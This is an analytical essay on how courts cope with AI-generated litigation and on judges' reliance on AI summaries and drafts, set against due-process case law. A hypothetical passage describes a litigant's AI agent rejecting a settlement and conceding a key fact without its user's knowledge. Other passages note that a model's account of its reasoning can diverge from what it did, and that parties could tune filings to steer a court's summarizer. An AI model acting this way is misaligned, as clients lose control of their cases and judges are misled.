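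Campbell Law Observer's *AI's Threat to Judicial Economy* concludes that sanctions have failed. It notes that federal courts sanctioned improper AI use 13 times in 2024 and that the number had reached 147 by September 2025. But the number would also rise if more people used AI or judges checked citations more carefully. To measure deterrence, researchers would need the share of AI-assisted filings that contain serious errors, before and after a court toughened its sanctions.

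Sanctions will probably become less useful as the software improves. Judges have mostly used them against invented citations, and an agent connected to a legal database can avoid those. If it files 200 motions with accurate citations, the judge has to show that the motions are frivolous or meant to cause delay, which is much harder than showing that a case does not exist.

### Disclosure and certification

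Some judges require litigants to say whether they used AI. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a Jacksonville judge's standing order requires everyone to certify either that they used no generative AI or that a person checked whatever it drafted. Arbel calls disclosure hopeless because courts can't reliably detect AI text, and once nearly everyone uses AI, disclosing it will be about as informative as disclosing the use of a search engine.

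Judges also disagree about what should happen to people who forget the certificate. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs' Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) describes one federal court that struck a plaintiff's motion over a missing certificate and another that held this was no reason to strike a filing. Striking filings for this reason could make someone lose a good claim over a form.

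On May 28, 2026, the Florida Supreme Court forbade local courts from requiring disclosure and instead changed the statewide rule on signatures. Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a lawyer, now vouches that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Courts can respond to a false statement with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

An older part of the same rule, which matters more for AI agents, makes the signer vouch for having read the document. If people obeyed it, no one could file faster than a person can read. A court could check compliance roughly by counting the pages each person signs. At 20 pages an hour, reading 600 pages takes 30 hours, so the filing system could automatically flag an account that signs that many in a day. An operator could avoid the flag by spreading the filings among many signers, but would then have to find people willing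 to risk sanctions.

This requirement is a small burden for someone with a good claim, unless they have trouble reading English. It also makes a particular person responsible for each filing. In December 2026, one judge included instructions to AI agents in an opinion, according to Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026). Such instructions work only if the agent follows them.

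### Early screening

Judges can also dismiss weak cases before the other side spends much on them. Arbel compares the plausibility standard from *Twombly* and *Iqbal* to "proof of work", the system that makes cheating expensive on some cryptocurrency networks. With AI, a detailed complaint no longer proves that anyone did the work. Arbel also worries that a chatbot will invent plausible facts and that a careless plaintiff will leave them in.

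So far, judges don't seem easy to fool, since they were more likely to dismiss the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged than the others. But someone has to read a complaint before a judge can dismiss it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lest We All Drown in a Sea of Slop* (2026) quotes a case in which Judge Brian Murphy of Massachusetts received a complaint of more than 100 pages. At two minutes a page, reading it would take over three hours, about as long as a federal judge has for an entire case.

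Courts could ask for evidence early instead of detailed writing. In some American lawsuits over toxic substances, judges make each plaintiff submit a doctor's statement about the injury and its cause, or face dismissal. Software can't honestly produce such a statement, but the requirement can also shut out sick people who don't have a doctor.

Judges can also give weak arguments less attention. In *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, decided on October 7, 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to people whose AI-generated submissions are not relevant, Mach reports. The litigant had told her that he used AI. Griffin set no page limit and did not say that judges may leave filings unread. Amy Salyzyn, a law professor, told Mach that courts must receive such material and consider how to deal with it. Someone who includes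 one good argument among 60 pages of bad ones still risks having it missed, because a judge has to notice an argument before deciding that it is relevant.

### Brazil's rules on abusive litigation

Brazil has tried more of these tools together than any other country discussed here. In October 2024 its National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the courts, issued *Recomendação nº 159 de 23 de outubro de 2024*. It defines abusive litigation as use of the courts that clearly exceeds the purpose of the right to sue, and covers defendants as well as plaintiffs. It lists 20 warning signs, including near-identical complaints, one dispute split into many cases, and a few lawyers bringing a large share of the claims.

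When a judge sees such signs, the CNJ suggests 17 possible responses. The judge can hold a hearing to find out whether the plaintiff knows about the lawsuit, ask for original documents, or check a request for a fee waiver against official databases. Plaintiffs who abandoned earlier cases may have to pay the costs of those cases before a new one goes ahead. This is fairer than charging everyone a higher fee. The hearing is also one of the few checks that an agent acting for thousands of people can't easily pass, because each person has to appear. But the court has to find time for the hearings. For courts as a whole, the CNJ recommends software that tracks filings by party and by lawyer and alerts judges to suspicious patterns.

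A study commissioned by the CNJ, *Diagnóstico sobre o Enfrentamento da Litigância Abusiva no Poder Judiciário* (2025), comes closest to measuring the results. Researchers compared 10,843 cases in which a court had discussed abuse with 18,928 ordinary ones, and interviewed 53 people, mostly from the justice system. They estimate that between 3% and 15% of civil cases in state courts show significant signs of abuse, depending on the court.

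Cases that raised questions of abuse were concentrated among a small number of lawyers, who represented many different plaintiffs. A limit per plaintiff would therefore miss most of the problem. A limit per lawyer would catch it, but would also restrict those lawyers' other cases. In some courts, the same lawyers handle between 5% and 20% of all civil cases, and most of those cases show no sign of abuse.

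Many of the people interviewed found it hard to say what the measures had achieved beyond greater awareness among judges, and they could not point to a fall in filings. They also said that when one court cracks down, the lawyers move to another. An agent could switch courts even more easily, since it can learn a new court's procedures in minutes.

The effect on good claims is just as unclear. Typically, the judge asks for more documents, the plaintiff's side does not provide them, and the judge dismisses the case without deciding who was right. The claim may have been fake, or the plaintiff may have been unable to get the documents. Interviewees said the extra demands fall hardest on vulnerable people, many of whom don't know what their lawyers are doing. Appeal courts seldom reverse these dismissals, but that mostly shows the documents were missing. A court could learn more by exempting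 a random tenth of suspicious cases from the extra demands and seeing how many won.

### Grouping similar cases

When many people have nearly the same claim, a court can decide the common question once. The CNJ recommends hearing related cases together where possible. A court can also pick one test case and put the others on hold until it ends. Suppose 150 passengers sue over the same late flight, and each case would take a judge 44 minutes, for a total of 110 hours. If the court instead spends ten hours deciding whether a storm excuses the airline, and then five minutes on each passenger's ticket, the total falls to 22.5 hours and no passenger loses the right to sue.

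Grouping similar claims and deciding a test case is the most promising response to automated mass claims, because software makes similar claims easy to sort as well as file. It would do little for civil-rights and employment cases, where the facts differ from one person to the next. It can also fail if either side wants to keep the cases apart. An airline that expects to lose can settle the test case and leave the question open for the other 149. A platform can have its software word each complaint differently so that the cases look unrelated, and it has a reason to do this if courts treat identical wording as a sign of abuse. Courts could avoid that problem by having claimants enter the flight number and arrival time on a standard form, then grouping the cases by those facts.

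## Does a judge who relies on AI summaries and drafts still oversee the case?

Software that sorts claims by flight number still lets the judge read whatever matters in each one. Courts also use software that summarizes files and drafts orders, and a judge who uses it may never open the papers. How much oversight the judge loses depends largely on whether the software runs before or after the judge decides.

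### What the tools do and what judges still read

Judges in the state courts of Ceará, Brazil, read as much of each case as they did before the courts adopted MIDAS, because the system is used after they rule. A clerk then has to prepare the document that carries out the ruling, such as a summons or an order to seize property. MIDAS groups rulings with similar wording, so a clerk can handle ten summons orders together and fill in only the names, addresses and amounts.

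Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (2026), in *AI and Judicial Productivity*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, report a trial of MIDAS with 62 clerks in the summer of 2025. Clerks with MIDAS produced about 10 more documents a day (37%), and the time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12. The estimate is imprecise enough that the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 documents a day. The court randomized the rulings but not the clerks, so some of the gain may come from faster clerks. Most of the urgent rulings also went to the group without MIDAS, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

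The trial did not measure quality. Pierri and colleagues say that a bad grouping only reduces efficiency, because the clerk stays in control. But a clerk who misses an error in a batch may repeat it ten times, and a summons starts a defendant's deadline running. Faster clerks could also just move the bottleneck to the judges. The court's next trial will cover the whole state and add a tool that helps judges draft their decisions.

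Brazil's Supreme Court launched a drafting tool, MARIA, in December 2024. It drafts headnotes, the official summaries published with judgments, and reports that recount the history of an appeal. Users can edit the headnotes, as Correio da Manhã (2024) reported. MARIA writes a headnote from an existing opinion, so the justice responsible for that opinion knows what the headnote should contain. A report, by contrast, comes before the decision, so a justice who starts from it reads a machine's account of the case first and has to choose to open the underlying file.

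In Brazil, Rio de Janeiro's ASSIS drafts decisions in each judge's own writing style, based on that judge's earlier rulings (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *Brazil*, 2026). This saves editing, but a draft that sounds like the judge may be harder for the judge to read critically. The labor courts' ChatJT had more than 26,000 users by November 2025, and a tool for summarizing legal documents was among its three most popular assistants, according to the federal judge Isabela Ferrari in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*. Brazil's national rules require a person to review AI text before it goes into a decision (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, *JudgeGPT*, 2025).

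Germany's best-known tool, OLGA, grew out of the diesel lawsuits. The justice ministry told the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, that it set up OLGA in 2022 for the Stuttgart appeal court, where each diesel panel had received more than 3,000 appeals. The Karlsruhe appeal court now uses it too (reply to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025). The papers in one appeal can exceed 180 pages. Spoenle's *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* describes how OLGA searches the first judgment, the appeal and the response for facts the judges have specified, such as engine type, mileage and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. It groups appeals with matching facts and inserts those facts into template decisions that the judges have written.

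OLGA shows the judge where in the file each fact came from. If the documents contradict each other, it shows the conflicting results and the judge chooses between them. Many cases then depend mainly on a short calculation. Under a 2023 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, an owner has no damages left if the car's resale value and the benefit of having driven it add up to more than the purchase price. If someone paid €30,000, got €16,000 worth of use and still has a car worth €15,000, the claim fails. The judge can check these three numbers in a few minutes and decides whether to read the other 180 pages.

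By the fall of 2025, fewer than 5,000 of more than 28,000 diesel appeals remained. OLGA probably helped, but the 2023 ruling had also settled a central legal question, and Spoenle offers no comparison with a court without the software.

A Frankfurt court has tested Frauke, a tool for flight-delay claims that analyzes filings, extracts basic data and suggests blocks of text for the judgment. A document of the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, describes the test and reports that German courts had 125,000 air-passenger cases in 2023, up 80% in a year. The judge still has to check the facts and decide whether the suggested text fits. That is realistic when a case depends on facts such as an arrival time and a storm, but much less so when the judge must decide which witness to believe.

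### What a summary leaves out

OLGA searches for the facts that judges specified. After the 2023 ruling, the Stuttgart judges needed additional facts, such as the date on which each car was first registered, and had to ask the parties for whatever was missing from the files. If an owner had argued for the new approach a year earlier, OLGA would have had no category for the argument, but a judge who read the appeal itself would have seen it.

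Summaries written by a language model are more flexible, but they can leave out important facts. Suppose page 31 of the caterer's papers is a delivery note that the hotel's manager signed at 6:10 p.m. The summary reads, "The parties dispute when the food arrived." A judge who checks that sentence against the file will find it accurate, but may never learn about the note. Checking a summary line by line catches false statements, but someone has to read the file to find omissions.

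*Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal* (Burgos, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of a court's own system. It compares unedited headnotes from the court's system, MARIA, with human-written headnotes for the same 17 constitutional cases, and rates both against the opinions. The table shows in how many of the 17 cases each headnote was adequate.

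| Criterion | Human headnotes | MARIA's drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the outcome accurately | 13 | 14 |
| Covers the case, the question and the reasons | 11 | 12 |
| Contains no invented facts or law | 17 | 16 |
| Adds no holding of its own | 16 | 7 |
| Is clear and concise | 13 | 3 |
| Overall | 9 | 2 |

MARIA did about as well as people at reporting what the court had decided and why. It invented facts in one of 17 cases. The opinion in that case cited several precedents without dates, and MARIA made up dates, including one that was wrong by more than eight years. That rate is low, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 30%.

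The added holdings are a bigger concern. A holding is the rule that later courts take from a case, and MARIA often wrote one that the opinion did not state. Burgos judged about half of these to be acceptable suggestions and the rest inadequate. Brazilian lawyers often cite the headnote in place of the opinion, so a holding that the reviewer missed could influence later cases. In another case, the opinion quoted a passage from the government lawyers' brief, and MARIA presented it as part of the court's reasoning. If a system made the same mistake when summarizing the parties' filings, the judge could take one side's argument for an established fact.

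People made mistakes too. One human-written headnote repeated the headnote of a related case and left out a second legal question, which MARIA's draft covered. Many of MARIA's low overall ratings came from wordiness, which was partly deliberate. Its developer told Burgos that a reviewer can cut surplus text more easily than they can add what is missing. This also makes sense for oversight, since a reviewer can see surplus text on the page.

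Headnotes are probably easier to write than summaries of a live dispute. An opinion states its result and usually has one main author, while a case file has at least two, each trying to draw attention away from the other's best point. Earlier studies that Burgos cites found recurring factual errors in AI summaries of Indian and British supreme court judgments, but the models they used are now well out of date. To learn how far judges can trust summaries of filings, researchers would have to give a current model both sides' papers from contested cases and count the important arguments it left out.

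### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Long before language models, psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Those without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events that needed a response. Those with a usually reliable aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to flag, even though the instruments were in front of them.

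Training does not necessarily solve this. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who got sound advice. Brazil relies partly on training as a safeguard and requires its judges to take a course before they use a language model in their work.

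Other studies have found less deference. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert, though they may have trusted both too much. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analyzed a Wisconsin field trial of about 1,900 bail cases, in which a judge received a computer-generated risk assessment for a randomly chosen subset. The assessments had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

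The Wisconsin judge could consider the risk assessment alongside the rest of the case, but a judge who reads only a summary has nothing to compare it with. That judge would miss the caterer's delivery note even without automation bias.

A draft order adds a different risk, because it suggests an answer before the judge has formed a view. Birte Englich and colleagues had 52 German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave an average sentence of about eight months, and those who rolled a low number about five. Unlike a dice roll, a draft order contains information about the case, so moving toward it will often be right. That also makes it hard to tell from the final decision whether the judge was persuaded by the draft or just didn't look further.

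None of these experiments had judges review a language model's summary of a contested file. They give good reason to expect that judges would miss errors, but the figures from cockpits and hospitals can't be applied to courtrooms.

### Orders that went out unchecked

Two American federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit in an opinion that contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in an order that listed people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

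Both judges explained themselves that October in letters to Senator Charles Grassley. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from information on the docket. Both said the document had gone out before the usual review. Since neither document went through that review, the incidents can't show whether it would have worked.

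Neals responded by putting the chambers' AI policy in writing. Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft and has staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites. The copies should stop invented citations, but they don't help catch an argument that the draft leaves out.

In Brazil in 2024, a judge signed a draft without knowing that a clerk had written it with ChatGPT. The draft contained false facts and invented precedents, and the defendant was wrongly convicted, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. A regional inspectorate closed the matter, finding no disciplinary offense by the judge or the clerk. The National Council of Justice then decided to investigate, but the result is confidential.

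These failures came to light because someone could look up a quotation or precedent and find that it did not exist. An order that cites real cases accurately but ignores the loser's best argument would look normal to almost everyone except the loser, so such orders may be more common than the known incidents suggest.

### Is it any different from relying on a law clerk?

Judges have long read clerks' memos instead of at least some filings, and clerks often write the first draft of an opinion. Clerks get tired, miss arguments and have views of their own. If a machine's summary is at least as accurate as a clerk's memo, accepting the memo but rejecting the summary may seem inconsistent.

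The judge is formally responsible whether a clerk or an AI system wrote the draft. Brazil's rules make judges "entirely responsible" for decisions they reach with an AI tool they subscribe to privately, although Ferrari notes that the rules contain no matching clause for tools that courts provide. In practice, though, a clerk has also read the file and can lose a job over a careless memo. The judge can ask what the clerk found hardest about the case, or which argument nearly changed the recommendation. A language model can answer such questions too, often well, but its account of how it reached a conclusion may not match what it did.

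In practice, help from staff and help from AI also overlap. In the New Jersey, Mississippi and Brazil cases, a member of the judge's staff had used the AI. A judge may therefore trust a memo because they think a clerk wrote it, when it came from a chatbot.

Clerks' mistakes are also more independent of each other than an AI model's. Suppose three appeal judges each rely on a memo from their own clerk, and each clerk has a 10% chance of missing the decisive argument. If the mistakes are unrelated, all three judges miss it in one case in 1,000. If the judges share one machine summary with the same error rate, they all miss it in one case in ten. Separate summaries from the same model would fall in between, because its output varies between runs but most of its weaknesses persist. In Burgos' sample, MARIA produced different headnotes for two identical opinions.

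Courts already accept some of this shared risk. Most justices of the U.S. Supreme Court pool their clerks, so one clerk's memo on a request for review goes to all of them. But a clerk's weakness affects the cases that clerk handles for a year or so, while a weakness in a system that thousands of judges use affects all of their cases until somebody notices it. If the parties' agents run on the same model, they may have the same blind spot and fail to point out what the system omitted.

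Lawyers have always written for their readers, and many know roughly what a particular judge's clerks like. This is easier when a court uses AI to summarize filings, because a party that knows which system the court uses can study how it responds and write papers to suit it. The summary could then favor whichever side understood the system better. An agent that files thousands of cases would have the data to learn how the system responds and a strong reason to do so. Judges would have some protection if each side could see the summary and object to it, and if the parties knew that a person might read the full file.

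The comparison with clerks therefore works best for a tool like OLGA, which handles a narrow task and lets the judge check the result, and worst for a general summary that the judge uses in place of the full case file.

### How could a court tell whether review is real?

The most direct way to check the summaries is to read some files in full. Suppose a federal judge picked 60 cases a year at random, about a tenth of the total, and read each file before looking at its summary. Based on the rough reading times used earlier, this would take about 100 hours a year. If the summaries left out something important in 5% of cases, the judge would have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission.

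Finding an error that affects 1% of files with the same confidence would require reading about 300 files, which is too many for one judge. But ten judges who use the same system could read 30 each and share the results. The selection has to be random, since a judge who opens only the files that look difficult will miss the errors that make a hard case look easy. Sampling also takes much longer if agents make each file longer.

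Linking each line of a summary to its source would make everyday checking faster. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) warn that if no one can trace how an AI system reaches its results, humans lose control and the system in effect acts autonomously. Links help a judge find wrong statements but don't reveal omissions. Software could partly make up for this by highlighting the pages that no line of the summary links to, so the judge could skim them for omissions like the delivery note.

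Time per decision is a cruder measure, but it can reveal extreme cases. A Brazilian judge came under investigation after the judge's monthly output rose from about 80 decisions to 969 in August 2024. Assuming eight-hour days, the time per decision fell from more than two hours to 11 minutes, enough to read five or six pages at two minutes each. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that inspectors found decisions without reasons, unanalyzed evidence and nonexistent precedents.

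A fixed minimum time would not work, however. The same institute reports that Brazilian judges issue about nine final judgments per working day, and estimates 100 to 150 rulings a day when routine orders are included. A judge who did nothing else would have three to five minutes for each. A court would have to compare the time spent on similar decisions, and even then a long time shows only that the judge could have read the file.

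Courts could also record how often judges change a draft. A judge might accept 99% of drafts because they are excellent or because the judge has stopped reading them, so the court also needs to know how many drafts need changes. Burgos rated 12 of MARIA's 17 headnotes inadequate, so if the court published most of them unedited, its review would be failing by that standard. If nobody has measured how many drafts need changes, a court could plant errors in drafts for closed cases, mix those drafts into a judge's training exercises and count how many errors the judge catches.

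Brazil's courts should have some of the data for this, because their systems must automatically record when a judge uses AI. The parties usually won't have it, because judges may choose whether to mention AI in a decision. Ferrari routinely uses AI for grammar, style and occasional brainstorming, and doesn't mention it in decisions.

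## What does due process require of a human judge?

In the United States, a losing party who suspects that the judge read only a machine's summary has a reasonable due process argument but almost no way to prove the facts behind it. Due process is the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which chiefly means notice, a chance to be heard and an impartial decision-maker. The leading decisions on what a decision-maker must read come from a dispute over livestock commissions that reached the Supreme Court four times.

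### The one who decides must hear

In 1933, the Secretary of Agriculture lowered the commissions that firms at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling animals. An assistant, not the Secretary, had heard the oral argument. The firms alleged that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence or considered their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to his staff. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", so the firms must have a chance to prove their allegations.

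The Court accepted that a decision-maker can hear a case by reading it. Parties may argue in writing, an examiner may take the evidence, and "competent subordinates" may sift and analyze it, but whoever makes the decision must still "consider and appraise" the evidence that justifies it. The Court was interpreting a statute that required a "full hearing" before a government department, but it called the Secretary's duty "akin to that of a judge", so it would be odd to expect less of an actual judge.

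The case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938, after the Secretary had testified about how he decided it. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and over 1,000 pages of exhibits, which would take some 370 hours to read at two minutes a page. The Secretary had "dipped into it from time to time", read the firms' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home, and discussed the proposed findings with officials. The Court assumed that he understood the evidence well enough, but it struck down his order because the officials who had argued the case against the firms had also drafted the 180 findings, and the firms could not see or answer them before he signed.

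These decisions are fairly clear about the extremes. A judge who signs a machine's draft without considering the evidence or the arguments has not heard the case. A judge who reads both sides' briefs and uses software to search the exhibits has done at least as much as the Secretary did. The answer is less clear for a judge who reads only a summary of the evidence and briefs, but that is probably too little. The Secretary at least read the firms' case in their own words, so he could notice an argument that his staff had missed.

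The best reply is that a machine's summary is a subordinate's digest, like a clerk's memo. If so, the court would need some evidence under *Morgan* that the software is "competent", and the judge would still have to appraise the summary, not just accept it.

Under Nevada's plan for unemployment-benefit appeals, software would read the hearing transcript and documents and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review and then sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025). Five minutes might be enough for an easy case if the referee also held the hearing and heard the evidence, but a referee who was not there could read only two or three pages in that time.

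The 1938 decision also gives courts a reason to show the parties any summary the judge relies on. The comparison isn't exact, because a neutral tool's summary is different from findings that one side wrote, and judges don't normally disclose their clerks' memos. It becomes much closer if a debt collector's agent attaches a machine-readable summary to each complaint and the court's software passes it to the judge without the debtor seeing it.

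### Why the loser usually can't find out

By the time the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court for the last time, the firms had questioned the Secretary in court about how he studied the record. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, and that questioning a judge in the same way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility". He added that the Secretary had handled the enormous record much as judges do in similar situations, so the justices evidently knew that judges don't read every page either.

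The rule exists for good reasons. Without it, anyone who lost could make the judge testify, and an agent could demand this in every case at no cost. But the rule leaves judges largely responsible for policing themselves.

Software might change this, because a court's computer system can record whether anyone opened a file, without requiring a judge to testify. But the log would still show how much of the record the judge had studied, which the 1941 decision protects, so a court might well refuse to give it to the losing party. Court administrators could still use the logs for their own checks.

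Another option is to examine the tool rather than the judge. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that government agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that audit their systems properly. If courts kept similar files on their own tools, a losing party could argue that a summarizer known to miss important evidence in one case in ten was unfit for use, without asking what the judge had read. Caputo also expects AI to let overseers question large records far more easily. A judge who asked a good system twenty pointed questions about 10,000 pages, and checked the answers against the documents, might understand them better than someone who read only parts of them.

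### How much procedure is enough?

*Morgan* deals with who has to consider the evidence. The usual test for how much procedure a person should get comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had decided, from medical reports and a questionnaire, that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. He argued that he should have a hearing before his benefits stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

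1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an additional or substitute safeguard would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, that disability can usually be judged from doctors' written reports, and that he could have a full hearing later and recover the missed payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients had won the right to a hearing before their payments stopped, because they might have nothing else to live on and their cases often turned on whom to believe. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Mathews*, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and had to sleep in one bed. The majority said that procedure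 should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

The test also matters in private lawsuits, because it is the court that orders a debtor to pay or a tenant to leave. Suppose agents for both sides have exchanged all the papers in a debt case and an eviction, the court's software has proposed a judgment in each, and the court must decide how much human attention to add. At the earlier estimate of $500 an hour, five minutes of a judge's time costs about $42 and half an hour costs $250. Assume that a wrong judgment costs the debtor $2,000 and that a wrongful eviction costs the tenant $20,000 in moving expenses, lost belongings and missed work. The table shows how often each safeguard would have to prevent a mistake to be worth its cost.

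| Safeguard | Cost | $2,000 debt | Eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge checks the key documents for five minutes | $42 | 1 case in 48 | 1 case in 480 |
| Judge holds a half-hour hearing | $250 | 1 case in 8 | 1 case in 80 |

The Court gave no such formula, and it said that cost alone can't decide the matter. But by this arithmetic, a hearing in every debt case would be worthwhile only if the software were getting a great many of them wrong, while a hearing in every eviction could easily be worthwhile. Eviction is also harder to reverse. A creditor can return money, but by the time a tenant wins an appeal, someone else may be living in the apartment.

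The kind of evidence matters too. A debt case often depends on account records, which resemble the medical reports in *Mathews*. An eviction may depend on whether the landlord agreed to take the rent late, and a judge may need to hear from both landlord and tenant to decide that. But account records won't show that a collector has sued the wrong person, and losing $2,000 can be devastating to someone with $150 in savings. A sensible rule would require a short human check in every debt case, a hearing for any debtor who asks for one, and an automatic hearing before any contested eviction.

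Good software on both sides could weaken the case for human attention. The debtor's agent might detect that the debt is too old to collect or that the name is wrong, which would otherwise be the judge's job in the many cases where nobody responds. If the five-minute check would have prevented a mistake in one debt case in 20, and the agent reduces that to one in 100, the check is no longer worth $42. *Mathews* allows for this because it refers to "substitute" safeguards, and a court could even supply the agent. The argument fails if the agents and the court's software miss the same errors.

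### How volume reduces everyone's procedure

More filings give the third factor more weight even if nothing about a particular tenant's case has changed. In the simple queue described earlier, a judge can finish 450 cases a year. When 400 cases arrive each year, one more raises the average number of unfinished cases by about a fifth of a case, but when 445 arrive, one more raises it by more than 22. The same half-hour hearing therefore delays other people far more in a busy court, and the government can truthfully say that the burden has grown.

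This is perverse because a litigant who floods the court helps to justify giving everyone else less process. If a landlord's AI agents file thousands of eviction cases, the court will find it harder to provide hearings, and the tenants will be the ones who lose protection. *Mathews* recognizes that resources are limited and warns that the cost of extra procedure "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". But that warning was about benefit claimants, who had not created the agency's workload as a strategy.

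Courts have some ways to resist this argument. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), where a private plaintiff sought to attach a defendant's home before trial, the Supreme Court adapted the third factor to focus on the plaintiff's interest and give less weight to the government's burden. A landlord has no legitimate interest in winning without anyone checking the claim. Charges for extra pages could also help pay for a human check. Volume also affects the second factor, because if overloaded judges rely more on summaries, mistakes become more likely and a human check becomes more valuable.

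### What a deadline means against an agent

*Mathews* describes the core of due process as notice of the case against a person and an "opportunity to meet it". That opportunity must suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard", a phrase the Court took from *Goldberg*. In *Goldberg*, the Court found writing a poor substitute for speaking because many welfare recipients could not write well enough to present their case and could not afford help.

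The same deadline can be much harder for one party to meet than for the other. Suppose the hotel's agent files a motion with exhibits that runs to 600 pages, and the caterer, who has no lawyer and no agent, has 14 days to respond. At two minutes a page, reading it takes 20 hours. If she has two free hours each evening, she has eight hours left to write her answer. If the agent files another 300 pages the next morning, she can't finish reading before the deadline. The hotel's software could answer a filing of the same length within a working day.

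She could use a chatbot, as many people in her position now do. That narrows the gap, but she may then respond to a summary of a motion she has never read. Courts should be wary of shortening deadlines on the assumption that free chatbots have made everyone equally capable.

A fairer deadline would grow with the length of the filing. The court could add a day for every 60 pages, which would give the caterer 15 extra days to answer 900 pages. Only the person responding would get the extra time, and they could still answer early, so the other side couldn't use long filings to force a delay. A landlord in a hurry would have a reason to keep the papers short. The court would still need page limits, because extra days don't help much with tens of thousands of pages.

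The Supreme Court addressed unequal legal help in *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), which concerned a father jailed for not paying child support. Neither parent had a lawyer. Applying the *Mathews* factors, the justices held that he had no automatic right to one, partly because a lawyer on only one side could make the proceeding less fair. But they said the court that jailed him should have told him that his ability to pay was the crucial question, given him a form for explaining his finances, and made a finding on whether he could pay. The same approach would suit a debtor facing an agent. A one-page form could list what the collector has to prove and leave space for the defendant to state whether the debt is theirs, whether it has been paid, and when the last payment was made.

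A machine's summary could improve due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the agency sent Eldridge its reasons and the evidence it considered most relevant before stopping his benefits. The Court counted this in the agency's favor because it let him address the right issues in his reply. A court could likewise have software reduce 900 pages to the four points the judge needs to decide, send the list to both sides, and let each object to it.

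### When does a client know what an agent has filed?

A party who uses an agent can also fail to get notice. Suppose the hotel offers the caterer $7,000 at two in the morning. Her agent rejects the offer, files a reply four minutes later and admits in passing that the food was twenty minutes late. By the time she finds out at breakfast, she has lost a settlement she might have wanted and may have conceded a fact that decides the case.

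The law generally treats clients as knowing what their human lawyers know, and holds them to what those lawyers file. That is tolerable because lawyers have a professional duty to keep clients informed, and a client can sue one who doesn't. An AI agent has no such duty and no license to lose. If courts treated delivery to an agent as delivery to its user, they would assume the user knew what was delivered, without the duty that makes this assumption fair for a lawyer's client.

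Garfield's clients approve each step, so they at least have a chance to know what is happening in their case, but a Brazilian passenger who has sold a flight-delay claim to a platform may never learn that there is a lawsuit. Even if a rule required someone to read and sign each filing, the signer could be a platform employee who has never spoken to the client.

If an agent needed approval for everything, users would soon start clicking "approve" without looking. It makes more sense to require approval only for steps that can lose the case: admitting a fact, dropping a claim, accepting or rejecting a settlement, and letting a deadline pass. The agent could take routine steps alone and list them in plain language. The papers that start a lawsuit should still go to the defendant in person. Someone who ignores an agent's messages, or stopped paying for it a year ago, should not lose a home because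 the summons went only to the software.

### European rules on automated judging

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. It does not mention humans, presumably because its drafters in 1950 did not imagine any other kind of judge. The closest European counterpart to *Morgan* is *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993), in which a judge had remarked during public deliberations that he had not had enough time to study the whole file. The European Court of Human Rights said that a tribunal must properly examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence, but it found no violation because it saw no sign that the judges had failed to do so. As in the United States, this duty is hard to enforce. A court that reads 50,000 pages to fulfill it may also fail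 to decide within the reasonable time that Article 6 requires.

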